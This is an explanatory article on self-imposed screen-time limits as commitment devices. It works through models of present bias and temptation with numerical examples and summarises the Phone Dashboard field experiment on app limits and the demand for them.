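# Screen-time limits and other commitment devices as evidence of present bias

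## What a self-imposed screen-time limit is

A screen-time limit is a cap on how long a person can use an app, a website or a device, usually within one day. Most phones and many apps let people set these limits for themselves. For example, a user might decide in the morning to cap a video app at 30 minutes a day. When the time runs out that evening, a message appears, and the user taps to ignore it and keeps watching.

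In October 2025, YouTube launched a timer that lets users limit their time on Shorts, its feed of short videos. Android Authority's *YouTube's new timer might help shake your Shorts addiction* (2025) reported that users can resume scrolling whenever they like. According to YouTube's *Set a Shorts feed limit*, a reminder appears when the time is up, with an option to dismiss or ignore the limit.

The morning and evening choices conflict. Economists often interpret the morning choice as a sign that the user expects to watch more in the evening than they now want to, and has acted on that expectation.

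### Why the cap is odd

In standard choice theory, a person ranks the available options and picks the best. If the user prefers to stop at 30 minutes and will still prefer that at nine o'clock, the cap does nothing, because they would stop anyway. If they will have good reason to keep watching by then, the cap prevents them from doing so. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) express this principle in symbols in *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the theory and evidence on self-restriction. If A is at least as good as B, removing B from a menu containing both leaves the menu's value unchanged.

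Their example is a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract just before a ten-mile training run, agreeing to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. A standard chooser who was certain to run the whole way might be indifferent to this contract, but she would refuse to sign if there were even a little uncertainty, such as from a sore ankle.

Economists call an arrangement like Rachel's a commitment device because it lets a person restrict their own later options or make some of them less attractive. Bryan and colleagues add two conditions. The main aim must be to help the person carry out a plan that their own behavior would otherwise be likely to derail, and the arrangement must have no strategic purpose towards anyone else. Buying a concert ticket in advance also locks in a later choice, but it usually fails the first condition because people usually do it for reasons other than self-control.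 The definition therefore depends on motive, which nobody can infer from the terms of the arrangement alone. A user who caps a video app to save mobile data, or to end an argument with a partner, may choose the same settings as one who doesn't trust themselves to stop watching in the evening.

### Present bias

A self-imposed screen-time limit makes sense only if the user's preferences change between setting the limit and reaching it. The usual explanation is present bias, which means that people give extra weight to immediate rewards and so choose differently in the moment than they would have in advance. A related term, temptation, refers to the extra pull that an activity has at the moment of choice but not when the person chooses ahead of time.

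In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, introduced the term "present-biased preferences" and studied them with a formula that Phelps and Pollak had proposed in 1968 and Laibson had brought back in the 1990s. Economists know it as quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here Uₜ is the value a person at time t places on everything from then on, and uₜ is the satisfaction, or utility, they get at time t. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary patience and shrinks utility a little more with each period of delay. The factor β (beta) multiplies all future utility once, however long the delay. The formula reduces to standard discounting when β equals 1, and the person is present-biased when β is below 1.

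An example with invented numbers shows how the formula produces the reversal. Another half hour of video gives the user 6 units of pleasure this evening and causes a loss of 9 units tomorrow through missed sleep and unfinished work. In this example, δ is 1 and β is 0.6. At breakfast, both the pleasure and the loss lie in the future, so β shrinks both. The half hour is worth 0.6 × (6 − 9) = −1.8 units, and the user wants to skip it. At nine that evening, the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the loss. The half hour is now worth 6 − 0.6 × 9 = +0.6 units, so the user keeps watching, despite having learned nothing new about the videos or about tomorrow. When δ is 1, the same reversal happens whenever the pleasure is smaller than the loss but larger than β times the loss.

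Ordinary impatience cannot make the user's morning and evening decisions differ. A low discount factor, δ, makes tomorrow count for less than this evening, but by the same proportion whether the user decides at breakfast or at nine at night. Nor can δ be very low over a single day, because the discounting would compound into more impatience over a year than anyone has. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias* that if someone cared just 1 percent more about today than tomorrow and discounted in the standard way, utility a year off would count for 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, of utility now.

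The same review stresses that present bias concerns immediate outcomes, so the interpretation of a limit depends on when it takes effect. When a user sets a cap at breakfast for the evening, they are choosing between two future outcomes, and β does not distort that choice. A cap set with the feed already open, and taking effect at once, is different because the user gives up an immediate pleasure.

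### What the user expects of themselves

The formula describes the user's preferences at each moment but not what they believe their later preferences will be. To capture that belief, economists add a second number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), which is the person's own estimate of their β. In Bryan and colleagues' scheme, a sophisticated person has β̂ equal to β and foresees the bias correctly. A naive person has β̂ equal to 1 and expects to have no bias. A partially naive person has β̂ between β and 1, so they expect some bias but underestimate it.

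In the example, the sophisticated user puts 0.6 into the evening sum and correctly predicts that they will watch on. The naive user puts in 1, gets 6 − 9 = −3, and wrongly expects to stop. Whether a partially naive user predicts correctly depends on β̂. With β̂ at 0.8, the sum is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, and the user wrongly expects to stop, as the naive user does. With β̂ at 0.65, the sum is just above zero, and the user correctly predicts that they will watch on but still underestimates the pull.

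In this model, people want a cap only if they have some awareness of the problem, and other conditions must also hold. O'Donoghue and Rabin took the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated, reasoning that a naive person would never worry about what their later self might choose. They also thought that people underestimate the gap between their present plans and their later behaviour, and saw both sophistication and naivete in how people predict their own behaviour.

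### Why scrolling fits the model

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish activities with immediate costs and delayed rewards, such as mowing the lawn, from activities with immediate rewards and delayed costs, such as seeing a film. People with present bias put off mowing the lawn and see the film too soon. Scrolling a feed belongs in the second group because each video is enjoyable right away, while most of the costs, such as lost sleep or a missed deadline, come later.

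People's complaints are also consistent with a self-control problem, which *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. When the researchers asked a sample of Americans what they do too much or too little of, social media and smartphone use were among the top five answers, along with exercise, retirement saving and healthy eating. These answers show dissatisfaction, but they don't show that β is below 1, since a person can regret how much they do something for many reasons.

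The formula also fits less closely than it seems to. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who opens a laptop to write an essay and ends up on Facebook. The student may have weighed the essay against the feed and given the essay too little weight. Or opening the laptop may have triggered a habit, without the student thinking of the essay at all. The formula describes only the first case. In the second, a limit might help mostly by interrupting the habit.

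### Kinds of limit

Lyngs and colleagues also made the standard inventory of these devices. In August 2018 they searched the Google Play, Apple and Chrome stores for apps and browser extensions that help people control their own device use. They narrowed 4,890 results to 367 tools and coded each tool's features from its store page. The table below lists the features that restrict or penalise use, or remove distractions. A tool can appear in more than one row.

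| Feature | Tools, out of 367 |
|---|---|
| Blocks an app or site completely | 132 |
| Blocks it after a set amount of time | 23 |
| Blocks it after a set number of launches | 3 |
| Adds a delay before it loads | 5 |
| Hides or strips out distracting elements, such as a news feed | 139 |
| Makes the block itself harder to remove | 50 |
| Attaches a real-world reward or punishment | 10 |

The last row includes Timewaste Timer, which charges users for spending more than an hour a day on Facebook, and Pavlok, a device that lets users give themselves electric shocks for visiting blacklisted sites. Other tools tracked use or reminded people of their goals without restricting anything.

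Time caps like the one in the breakfast example were rare in this market, and outright blockers were common. But these figures count products, and one popular app can have more users than a hundred obscure ones. They also leave out the caps that phone makers build in. By 2023, screen-time tools came preinstalled on all iPhones and Android phones (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, *SwitchTube*, 2023).

Someone other than the user can also set the cap. A parent can put a daily Shorts limit on a child's supervised YouTube account. A Virginia law that took effect in January 2026 makes a cap the default. WTVR's *Judge halts Virginia's new social media restrictions for minors* describes a limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16, which parents can raise or lower. A federal judge blocked enforcement in February, according to CNA's *Judge blocks Virginia law restricting social media for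 children* (2026). In August, an appeals court denied the state's request to enforce the law despite that ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026).

A screen-time limit is direct evidence about the people it restricts only if they chose it themselves. A cap imposed by a parent or legislature is evidence about whoever imposed it. If a 14-year-old stops at one hour because the app stops, that doesn't show what they expect of themselves. A default that someone leaves in place is not much better evidence, since they may never have noticed it.

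### Hard and soft limits

Self-chosen limits can also be hard or soft. Users cannot lift a hard limit once they reach it, but they can lift a soft one, either at once or after some delay or effort. Lifting, extending or ignoring a limit after reaching it is called an override, or a snooze in some tools.

The iPhone's app limit is soft. Users can take one more minute, ask for a reminder in 15 minutes, or ignore the limit for the rest of the day, according to The Mac Observer's *How to Disable the “One More Minute” Screen Time Limit on iPhone*. Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad* says the owner can also delete the limit at any time. Freedom, desktop software cited by Lukoff and colleagues, is hard because it blocks websites with no override option. Focusly, a browser extension in the 2019 inventory, falls between the two. It lets users into a blocked site after they correctly type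 a sequence of 46 arrow keys. The same feature can be soft for one person and hard for another. An adult can dismiss their own Shorts limit on YouTube, but a limit set by a parent stops the child from scrolling the feed for the rest of the day.

Some economists define hard and soft commitments differently. Bryan and colleagues call a commitment hard when failure carries a large real penalty, typically money, and soft when the consequences are mainly psychological. By their definition, Rachel's $1,000 contract is hard, although nothing stops her from breaking it.

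A hard limit is stronger evidence than a soft one that the person setting it expects to choose badly later. Under standard choice theory, people should value the chance to change their minds. Accepting a hard limit gives up that chance, while setting a soft one gives up very little.

### What a recommender system records

The video app in the example uses a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each. Engineers commonly train such a system on records of past behaviour, such as clicks and minutes watched, and it then favours the items with the highest predicted response. YouTube, for example, uses video views as signals for recommending other videos. A system that learns only from clicks and watch time gets data from every video the user watches after dismissing the cap at nine in the evening,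 but none from the user's decision at breakfast to set the cap, because that was a change in a settings menu.

### Two questions

Whether that is a defect depends on two things. One is what researchers can infer from uptake, the share of people offered a commitment device who choose to use it. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote that researchers looking for proof of time-inconsistent preferences treat commitment devices as "smoking guns". By 2015, the pair worried that researchers were sometimes too quick to attribute any commitment they observed to sophisticated present bias.

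The other question is what authority a limit has once someone has set it. Even if the morning user foresaw the evening correctly, the limit may still be a mistake. Bryan and colleagues raise this problem about Rachel, whose two choices conflict. The choices alone cannot show when she was better informed. She was thinking about her training when she signed the contract, but she may know more about how hard running is on her once she is out on the road.

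## Why a person who expects temptation may want a limit, or refuse one

A user who sets a screen-time cap at breakfast is acting on how they expect to behave that evening. Whether they want the cap, and how much they would pay for it, depends on how much they expect to overdo their watching and how much they would lose if the cap stopped them when they had a good reason to continue.

### A model of temptation

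Allcott and colleagues describe this forecast with a model built for a single tempting good. Before the day begins, x hours on an app are worth u(x) dollars to the user. In the moment, the user chooses the number of hours that maximises

u(x) + γx

Here γ (gamma) is the strength of temptation, in dollars per hour. It adds to the value of each hour of use now, whereas the β in quasi-hyperbolic discounting reduces the value of everything that comes later. Either one makes people use the app for longer than they would have chosen in advance, and Allcott and colleagues note that the two models make similar predictions. Their full model also includes habit, so that using the app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow, but the example below leaves habit out.

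A second number, γ̃ ("gamma-tilde"), is the temptation the user expects. Before the day, they predict that they will maximise u(x) + γ̃x. Like β̂, γ̃ measures self-awareness, and ranges from 0 for a fully naive user to γ for a fully sophisticated one.

The decision to set a cap depends only on γ̃, the temptation the user expects. Users compare the hours they would like to spend with the hours they expect to spend, and actual temptation, γ, affects that comparison only if they know about it. If they want a cap for reasons of self-control, γ̃ must be above zero. Allcott and colleagues accordingly interpret the use of limits in their experiment as evidence of perceived self-control problems. Limit use does not reveal the size of γ, because someone who foresees a small part of a huge temptation may want the same cap as someone who foresees all of a small one. A person who overestimates temptation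 might even set a cap when γ is zero.

### What the cap is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that x hours of video are worth u(x) = 4x − x² dollars to the user. One hour is worth $3, two hours are worth $4, and three hours are worth only $3, because the lost sleep and unfinished work outweigh the pleasure of the third hour. The ideal is therefore two hours.

Now let γ be 2. In the moment, the user maximises 4x − x² + 2x, which gives 3 hours. By their morning standard, 3 hours is worth $3 and 2 hours would have been worth $4, so temptation costs them $1 a day. A fully aware user foresees this and would pay up to $1 a day for a hard 2-hour cap.

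A user who expects γ̃ = 1 predicts that they will watch for 2.5 hours. That would be worth 10 − 6.25 = $3.75, so they expect to lose only $0.25 and would pay at most that much for the cap. A fully naive user predicts 2 hours and would pay nothing. All three users actually watch for 3 hours and lose $1.

Someone who expects only half of their overshoot is therefore willing to pay a quarter as much for a limit as someone who expects all of it, because the loss in this example equals the square of the overshoot in hours. The first few minutes beyond the ideal do almost no harm, and each further minute does more than the last. The exact ratio depends on the shape of u(x), but whenever harm grows this way, partial naivete lowers willingness to pay more than proportionately.

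This makes a low price hard to interpret. A researcher who saw the second user offer $0.25 and assumed that people correctly foresee their own temptation would infer a γ of 1 and underestimate the temptation by half. To find γ, researchers need other evidence, such as the gap between predicted and actual use, which Allcott and colleagues also measured.

### Days when more is worth it

So far every day has been the same, so a hard cap at the ideal could do no harm. But on some days people have good reasons to want more from an app, such as being ill in bed or on a long train journey. Suppose that on those days u(x) = 8x − x². The ideal is then 4 hours, worth $16.

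With γ still at 2, the user watches for 5 hours on a high-value day and gets $15. A hard 2-hour cap would reduce that to $12. The cap therefore costs the fully aware user $3 on a high-value day and saves them $1 on an ordinary one. If they must decide before knowing which kind of day it will be, the cap is worth setting only if fewer than 1 in 4 days are high-value.

The half-aware user expects to watch for 4.5 hours on a high-value day and get $15.75. They expect the cap to cost them $3.75 on those days and save them $0.25 on the others, so they would accept it only if fewer than 1 day in 16 were high-value.

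| Expected temptation (γ̃) | Expected saving from the cap, ordinary day | Expected cost of the cap, high-value day | Accepts the cap if high-value days are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fully aware) | $1.00 | $3.00 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 (half aware) | $0.25 | $3.75 | 1 in 16 |
| 0 (fully naive) | $0 | $4.00 | Never accepts |

Suppose 1 day in 10 is high-value. The half-aware user expects the cap to cost them 15 cents a day on average, so they turn it down. Given how they actually behave, the cap would have made them 60 cents a day better off. The refusal is consistent with their beliefs and does not show that they have no self-control problem. A fully aware user with the same temptation would also refuse if high-value days were common enough.

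### The commitment puzzle

The same reasoning bears on the scarcity of commitment devices, which has troubled economists who work on present bias. If many people are present-biased and know it, they should want ways to bind themselves, and companies should be selling such devices. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, called commitment a "problematic prediction" because there is so little of it in the economy. In most experiments, only a minority of participants choose to restrict themselves, and they rarely agree to pay much to do so. In one study he cites, by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, commitment was popular when it was free but not when it had a price.

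Three years later, in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) tried to list the pure commitment devices that markets had produced without help from behavioural economists. By "pure" he meant devices that people use only to restrict themselves, with no side benefit such as a tax break. The list was short, but several entries concerned screens, including web-blocking software such as Freedom and deleting a distracting app from a phone or tablet. It also included alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Laibson wrote that he had saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app from his iPad.

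His 2015 paper tests whether the standard model predicts more commitment than this. A person has to do a one-hour chore once. What they give up by doing it depends on how else they could use the hour, which changes from day to day and which they learn only when the day comes. Each day of delay leaves them worse off by a fixed amount. Before the first day, they can bind themselves to do the chore on that day or leave their later selves free to choose when to do it.

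Laibson sets β at 0.7, a typical estimate. In his main example, the hour needed for the chore is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40, and each day of delay costs $5. Even a fully sophisticated person declines to commit. If she stays free, the expected total cost of the chore and the delays is about $16. Committing to act on the first day raises it to $20, the average cost of the hour, because she must act even when the hour is expensive. Someone with no present bias would expect to pay $15, so the bias costs her about $1, while committing would cost her about $4 more than staying free.

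Changing the numbers can make commitment attractive, but only within a limited range. If it becomes harder to predict how burdensome the hour will be on a given day, the person prefers flexibility. If delay becomes more harmful, the person does the chore at once and doesn't need a deadline. Laibson shows that partial naivete narrows the range from both ends for a person whose real β is 0.7 but who expects it to be 0.85, and with full naivete the range disappears.

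A price reduces demand for commitment even more. Laibson guesses that setting up a commitment contract costs about $5 in fees and hassle. At that price, a sophisticated person in his model wants to commit only when the cost of the hour is nearly certain, or when the uncertainty and the cost of delay are both far higher than in his example. Once the price reaches $3.53, a partially naive person doesn't want to commit even when the cost of the hour is nearly certain. Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is a special case, though he allows that some people may want devices that are free or nearly free.

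Phone limits are nearly free, and a user who sets one once can benefit every evening, whereas the deadline in Laibson's model helps with only one chore. Even the half-aware user in the example expects to gain $7.50 from the 2-hour cap over a month of ordinary days. Laibson's calculations are therefore consistent with some people using phone limits, but they do undercut the inference that weak demand for limits means weak temptation.

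It is less clear how much of the missing demand comes from naivete. In the 2018 lecture, Laibson says that most field evidence points to substantial naivete. He describes an experiment by Fedyk in which participants did a tiring task at different times. Their behaviour implied a β of 0.82. They put other participants' β close to that, at 0.87, but put their own at 1.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. People like these would see why others might need a cap but see no need for one themselves. Not everyone can be fully naive, though, since some people choose restrictions for their own sake. Laibson wrote in 2015 that he doubted many people were completely naive, and in the lecture he assumes full naivete to keep the model simple.

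The lecture also complicates the puzzle with two examples, colleges that ban laptops in class and employers that set intermediate deadlines. These rules appear to help people with self-control problems, but the institutions seldom advertise them. If students and workers were sophisticated, the rules should attract them. If they were naive, they would not want the rules, and a company would often profit more from exploiting them than from helping them.

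Laibson argues that people often choose a job or a college by looking at ratings, reputations and how satisfied other people are, without predicting their own behaviour there. An employer whose deadlines lead to good work and good pay will score well on those measures, so it can attract workers who would never have asked for a deadline. He calls this a model-free equilibrium because people rely on records of past satisfaction instead of a model of what they will do.

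Outside enforcement is weak at home, where there is no employer to provide it. Laibson says his wife does an excellent job of making him turn off his computer, phone and iPad at certain times of day, but he calls marriage a crude tool for the purpose. Most scrolling happens where no institution has an interest in stopping it. A user who doesn't foresee the problem will not set a limit, and usually nobody else will set one for them.

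### Choosing the best restriction

Laibson's person can choose only between a fixed deadline and complete freedom. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask what restriction people would choose if they could design any they liked.

In their model of saving, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and spending later, k. A taste shock, θ (theta), makes spending now more or less valuable, and the person learns θ only when the time comes. Looking ahead, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending now and later. In the moment, they maximise θU(c) + βW(k). The earlier self can rule out some divisions in advance, and the later self picks from what remains.

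θ is private, so nobody else can check whether today really is a special day. If an outsider could, the person could write a contract that allowed more spending on special days only. Without that check, the later self can always claim that today is special. A screen-time limit has the same weakness, because the phone can't detect whether its owner is ill in bed or just tempted.

Amador and colleagues find that the best rule is often a simple one that requires a minimum level of saving and leaves the person free above it. For an evening with a fixed number of free hours, the equivalent is a cap on scrolling, which guarantees a minimum of time for everything else. A later self with shock θ makes the choice that the earlier self would want for a shock of θ/β. Suppose that β is 0.6 and θ never exceeds 2. A later self with a shock above 1.2 then wants more scrolling than the earlier self would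 approve on any day that could occur, so a cap can rule out the excess without losing useful flexibility.

In the video example, a 4-hour cap is of this kind. The morning user never approves of more than 4 hours, even on a high-value day. The cap makes no difference on ordinary days, when they would stop at 3 hours, and saves them $1 on high-value days, when they would otherwise watch for 5. A fully aware user who turns down a 2-hour cap because 1 day in 3 is high-value should still accept a 4-hour one, provided it is free. The strictness of the cap a person chooses is therefore a poor measure of how much temptation they expect. Someone may choose a loose cap because they expect little temptation or because their good reasons to watch vary a lot.

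When the taste shock can take any value in a range, a plain minimum-savings rule is the best possible restriction only if, roughly, the probability of a shock does not fall too steeply as the shock gets larger. When temptation is mild, almost any distribution of shocks meets this condition. Stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum or, for an app, a lower cap.

If the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that removes options from the middle. Suppose the app in the video example allowed only 2 hours or 4 hours. For any γ below 2, the user would choose 2 hours on an ordinary day, because 4 hours would be too much even when they are tempted. They would choose 4 hours on a high-value day, and so watch the ideal amount on both kinds of day. Amador and colleagues prove a similar result for two possible shocks, and point out that it depends on a clear gap between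 them.

Another possibility is what economists call money burning, in which the person may have more now but must waste something to get it. Focusly's sequence of 46 arrow keys is an example, since typing it benefits nobody. The original paper held that waste was never needed with only two shocks, and that in the general case it was unnecessary at the point where the minimum starts to bind. Ambrus and Egorov corrected both results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that waste can be part of the best contract with two shocks, and that with a continuous range it can even fall on the person with the strongest need to spend. A soft limit with an irritating override may therefore be what a well-informed user would choose, rather than a badly made hard limit, because it still allows more screen time on evenings when that is worth the trouble.

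### Wanting fewer options while expecting to resist

In every case so far, the cap is valuable because it changes what the person does. A person sure of stopping at 2 hours would have no use for it. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) drops the assumption that a cap must change behavior to be valuable.

"Temptation and Self-Control" (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the example of a woman deciding what to eat for lunch. In the morning, she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant so that the hamburger isn't available, or go somewhere that serves both and order the vegetarian dish anyway. In the second case she eats what she planned to eat, but resisting the craving is unpleasant.

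Gul and Pesendorfer model this as a preference over menus, meaning the sets of options that a person will face later. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maximums run over the options in A. The function u gives the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. When the time comes, the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The gap between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one they pick is the cost of self-control.

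Suppose u is 5 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the dish and 2 for the hamburger. Faced with both, she compares 5 + 0 with 2 + 2 and orders the vegetarian dish. The menu with both is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her, because resisting the hamburger takes away 2 units. The menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5, and the menu with only the hamburger is worth 2. She would therefore give up to 2 units to have the hamburger removed from the menu, even though she wouldn't order it.

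Gul and Pesendorfer define self-control by this ranking, in which a person prefers the good option alone to a choice between the two, and prefers that choice to the bad option alone. Someone who expected to give in would be indifferent between having the choice and having only the hamburger, since they would eat the hamburger either way.

In the video example, the two theories can predict the same behaviour but different prices that the user would pay for a cap. Suppose that u(x) is again 4x − x², v(x) is 2x, and the user has 4 free hours. They maximise u + v and watch for 3 hours, as before, but resisting a fourth hour also causes them strain that they would pay $2 to avoid. The 2-hour cap saves them $1 of overuse and $2 of strain, so it is worth $3 to them. A researcher who attributed the whole $3 to expected overuse would estimate γ̃ at about 3.5, when the pull is really 2. The strain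 of resisting therefore makes willingness to pay overstate temptation, whereas partial naivete makes it understate temptation.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, a limit can help by sparing the user the strain of resisting temptation. A hard cap does this by making the tempting hours unavailable. If the user can dismiss the cap with one tap, they still have to resist, so it would do little to relieve the strain, though it might still work as a reminder.

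Their person is not present-biased in the sense of the β formula. Her preferences over menus and meals stay the same from morning to lunchtime, so she has no reason to constrain a later self who wants something different. A follow-up, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), argues that a model of this kind can also explain the reversals that led economists to time-inconsistent preferences. In finite settings, it can produce any behaviour that the time-inconsistent approach produces, and it also allows for self-control. Amador and colleagues combined the two approaches in an extended model, where a parameter sets how hard it is to resist temptation. As that difficulty approaches infinity, the preferences become quasi-hyperbolic. Demand for a limit is thus evidence that people expect temptation, but it cannot show that they discount the future quasi-hyperbolically.

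Temptation might also take forms that Gul and Pesendorfer's model excludes. The model rests on an axiom called set betweenness, under which, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu that combines the two is no better than A and no worse than B. This implies that only the most tempting option causes strain. A user with two distracting apps would get no relief from blocking the less tempting one, unless they would otherwise have opened it. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might instead add up, so that a longer menu is harder to resist. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the axiom rules out plausible and interesting forms of temptation, and they propose two alternative axioms. Users who block several apps at once may be reacting to temptations that add up.

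### Telling the two apart

People who expect to give in to temptation are hard to tell apart from people who expect to resist it, because once a commitment device such as an app block is in place, nobody can observe whether the person would have given in. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment.

In Toussaert's experiment, participants did a tedious task during which they could be tempted to read a story. They first ranked menus that did or did not give them access to the story. The rankings distinguish people who expect to resist from people who expect to give in. Both prefer to have no access, but only those who expect to resist also prefer having the choice to being committed to the story. A random mechanism then decided which menu each participant received, so some people who had asked for no access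 still faced the choice, and Toussaert could observe whether they read the story.

Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control types would. When these participants faced the choice, virtually all of them resisted the story, as they had predicted. They had wanted the restriction even though they could resist without it. The quasi-hyperbolic model cannot explain this, because in that model a restriction is valuable only if it changes what a person does.

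The share may not carry over to phones. A story in a laboratory is one temptation on one occasion, while a feed is there every evening and changes to suit the user, so resisting it may be harder and less common. But the result shows that the type exists, which affects how to judge a limit. Suppose a user sets a 2-hour cap and their average use stays at 2 hours. On the quasi-hyperbolic account, the cap has achieved nothing. But if the user had been stopping at 2 hours by effort every night, the cap may have spared them that effort, and a record of minutes watched would not show the gain. Toussaert similarly suggests that policies restricting access to tempting options could improve welfare by more than standard models of present bias predict.

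## The Phone Dashboard experiment on app limits

How well these models describe ordinary phone users depends on how strong temptation is and how much of it people foresee. *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 journal article by Allcott and colleagues, estimates both using an experiment that ran from March to July 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the study, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. For some participants, it also enforced daily time limits they set for themselves.

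### Who took part

The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads that gave no hint of the study's subject. About 3.3 million people saw an ad, 26,101 clicked on it, and 5,320 installed Phone Dashboard and finished an intake survey. Participants had to be US residents aged 18 to 64 who regularly used only one smartphone, an Android. After a baseline survey, the researchers dropped everyone who failed data-quality checks. They also dropped the 5 percent who already used another app to limit their phone use, who were the people who had shown the clearest demand for limits. Of the 2,126 who remained, the analysis covers the 1,933 who stayed to the end.

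The average participant was 34 and spent 333 minutes a day on the phone, including 153 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. People in pilot studies had found these six especially tempting, and most of the results concern them.

### The limits and the bonus

Three weeks after the baseline survey, researchers randomly gave 60 percent of participants the ability to set limits. The other 40 percent kept a version of Phone Dashboard without limits and never heard about them. Both groups could look up their own screen time, so a difference between them comes from the limits rather than from seeing the figures.

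People in the limit group could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Phone Dashboard warned them when five minutes and then one minute remained, and closed the app when the time ran out. One in five could not extend the time, and most of the others could do so only after a delay. People could also turn the limits off permanently, and about 4 percent did.

Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so someone scrolling at nine in the evening could not loosen that night's limit in the settings. In the plan they registered as the experiment began, Allcott and colleagues explained that such a limit does not affect present use and so reveals what people want for the future.

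Participants didn't have to set limits and earned nothing for doing so, but the researchers guided them through the process. In the survey, the researchers gave instructions, asked how long participants would like to spend on each of the six apps over the next three weeks, and encouraged them to enter those numbers as limits. They repeated the exercise three weeks later and offered an optional review three weeks after that.

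A separate draw offered a quarter of participants a bonus for using the six apps less. They earned $50, up to a maximum of $150, for every hour their average daily use over a 20-day period fell below a benchmark, which works out at $2.50 for each hour they cut. The benchmark was the person's average daily use in the baseline weeks, rounded up to a whole hour. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it started. Because the two draws were independent, people with the bonus were as likely as anyone else to have limits, so the researchers could estimate the effects of the bonus and the limits separately.

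### What the limits did

A five-hour cap means little to someone who never spends more than one hour on an app. To count only limits that would have made a difference, Allcott and colleagues calculated "limit tightness", the time a person's limits would have removed from their use in the baseline weeks. For one app with a limit of h minutes, it is

H = average over baseline days of max(0, x − h)

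where x is the number of minutes the person spent on the app that day. Suppose someone watched videos for 50, 20 and 40 minutes on three baseline days and later set a 30-minute limit. The limit would have removed 20 minutes, nothing, and 10 minutes, so its tightness is 10 minutes a day. A person's total is the sum across their apps, and an app without a limit adds zero.

By this measure, about 89 percent of the limit group set a binding limit at some point. In the last three weeks, which began three weeks after the final survey, 78 percent still had one. A limit counts as binding even if it would have cut only a few minutes from a single baseline day, but average tightness was much higher, at 53 minutes a day, including 20 for Facebook.

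Actual use fell by less, mainly because people extended their limits. Access to the feature cut time on the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, or 16 percent of the control group's use. This average includes people who had access but set no limits. The reduction was 24 minutes in the first three weeks and still 19 in the final week, so novelty cannot explain most of it.

About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the phone, where people were less likely to have set limits, so total phone time fell by roughly 10 minutes a day. Participants also reported spending about 4 more minutes a day on the six apps on other devices, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The bonus cut use of the six apps by 56 minutes a day without any detectable shift to other apps. The researchers leave explaining this difference to future work.

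People with limits reported slightly fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or staying on the phone longer than they intended. They also viewed the effect of phone use on their lives more favourably, but their overall well-being did not measurably change. The improvement across all the survey measures combined was two to three times as large among people who were initially more interested in restricting their phone use. This suggests that the limits helped the people who wanted them most, although the evidence is self-reported by people who knew they had a tool for cutting down.

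### Measuring the demand for limits

The simplest measure of demand for the limits is uptake, which shows that people expect some temptation but doesn't measure how much they expect. Uptake was 78 percent, far higher than for almost all the commitment devices in an earlier review that Allcott and colleagues cite.

The baseline survey is a reason to interpret the uptake of limits cautiously. In that survey, 34 percent of participants said they were not at all interested in setting limits on their phone use. But only 11 percent of the limit group never set a binding limit, so at least two-thirds of the uninterested participants must have set one after getting the feature and instructions. Some may have found limits useful, and others may have been curious or followed the suggestion. Allcott and colleagues address the objection that uptake can reflect noise or a wish to please researchers by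 pointing out that people kept their limits for 12 weeks.

After three weeks with the feature, the limit group filled in a price list that measured how much they valued the limits. Each row offered a choice between keeping the limits for another three weeks and losing them in return for money. The payment fell from $20 in the top row to minus $1 in the bottom row, where the person would have to pay $1 to lose the limits. People typically take the money in the top rows and keep the limits further down, and the row where they switch shows how much they value the limits. For example, someone who would give up the limits for $5 but not for $4 values them at between $4 and $5.

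To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers picked a few of them at random, drew one row for each, and carried out the person's choice in that row. Because the randomly drawn row sets the price, a false answer cannot get anyone a better deal and can only leave them with the option they like less. The researchers picked only five people, or 0.2 percent of participants, so the choice had no consequences for almost everyone, although participants did not know that when they answered.

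On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. About 58 percent would give up some money, and 20 percent would give up more than $10. Roughly four in ten therefore put no positive value on the limits, though nearly nine in ten had used them at some point. This fits Laibson's calculations about the effect of a price.

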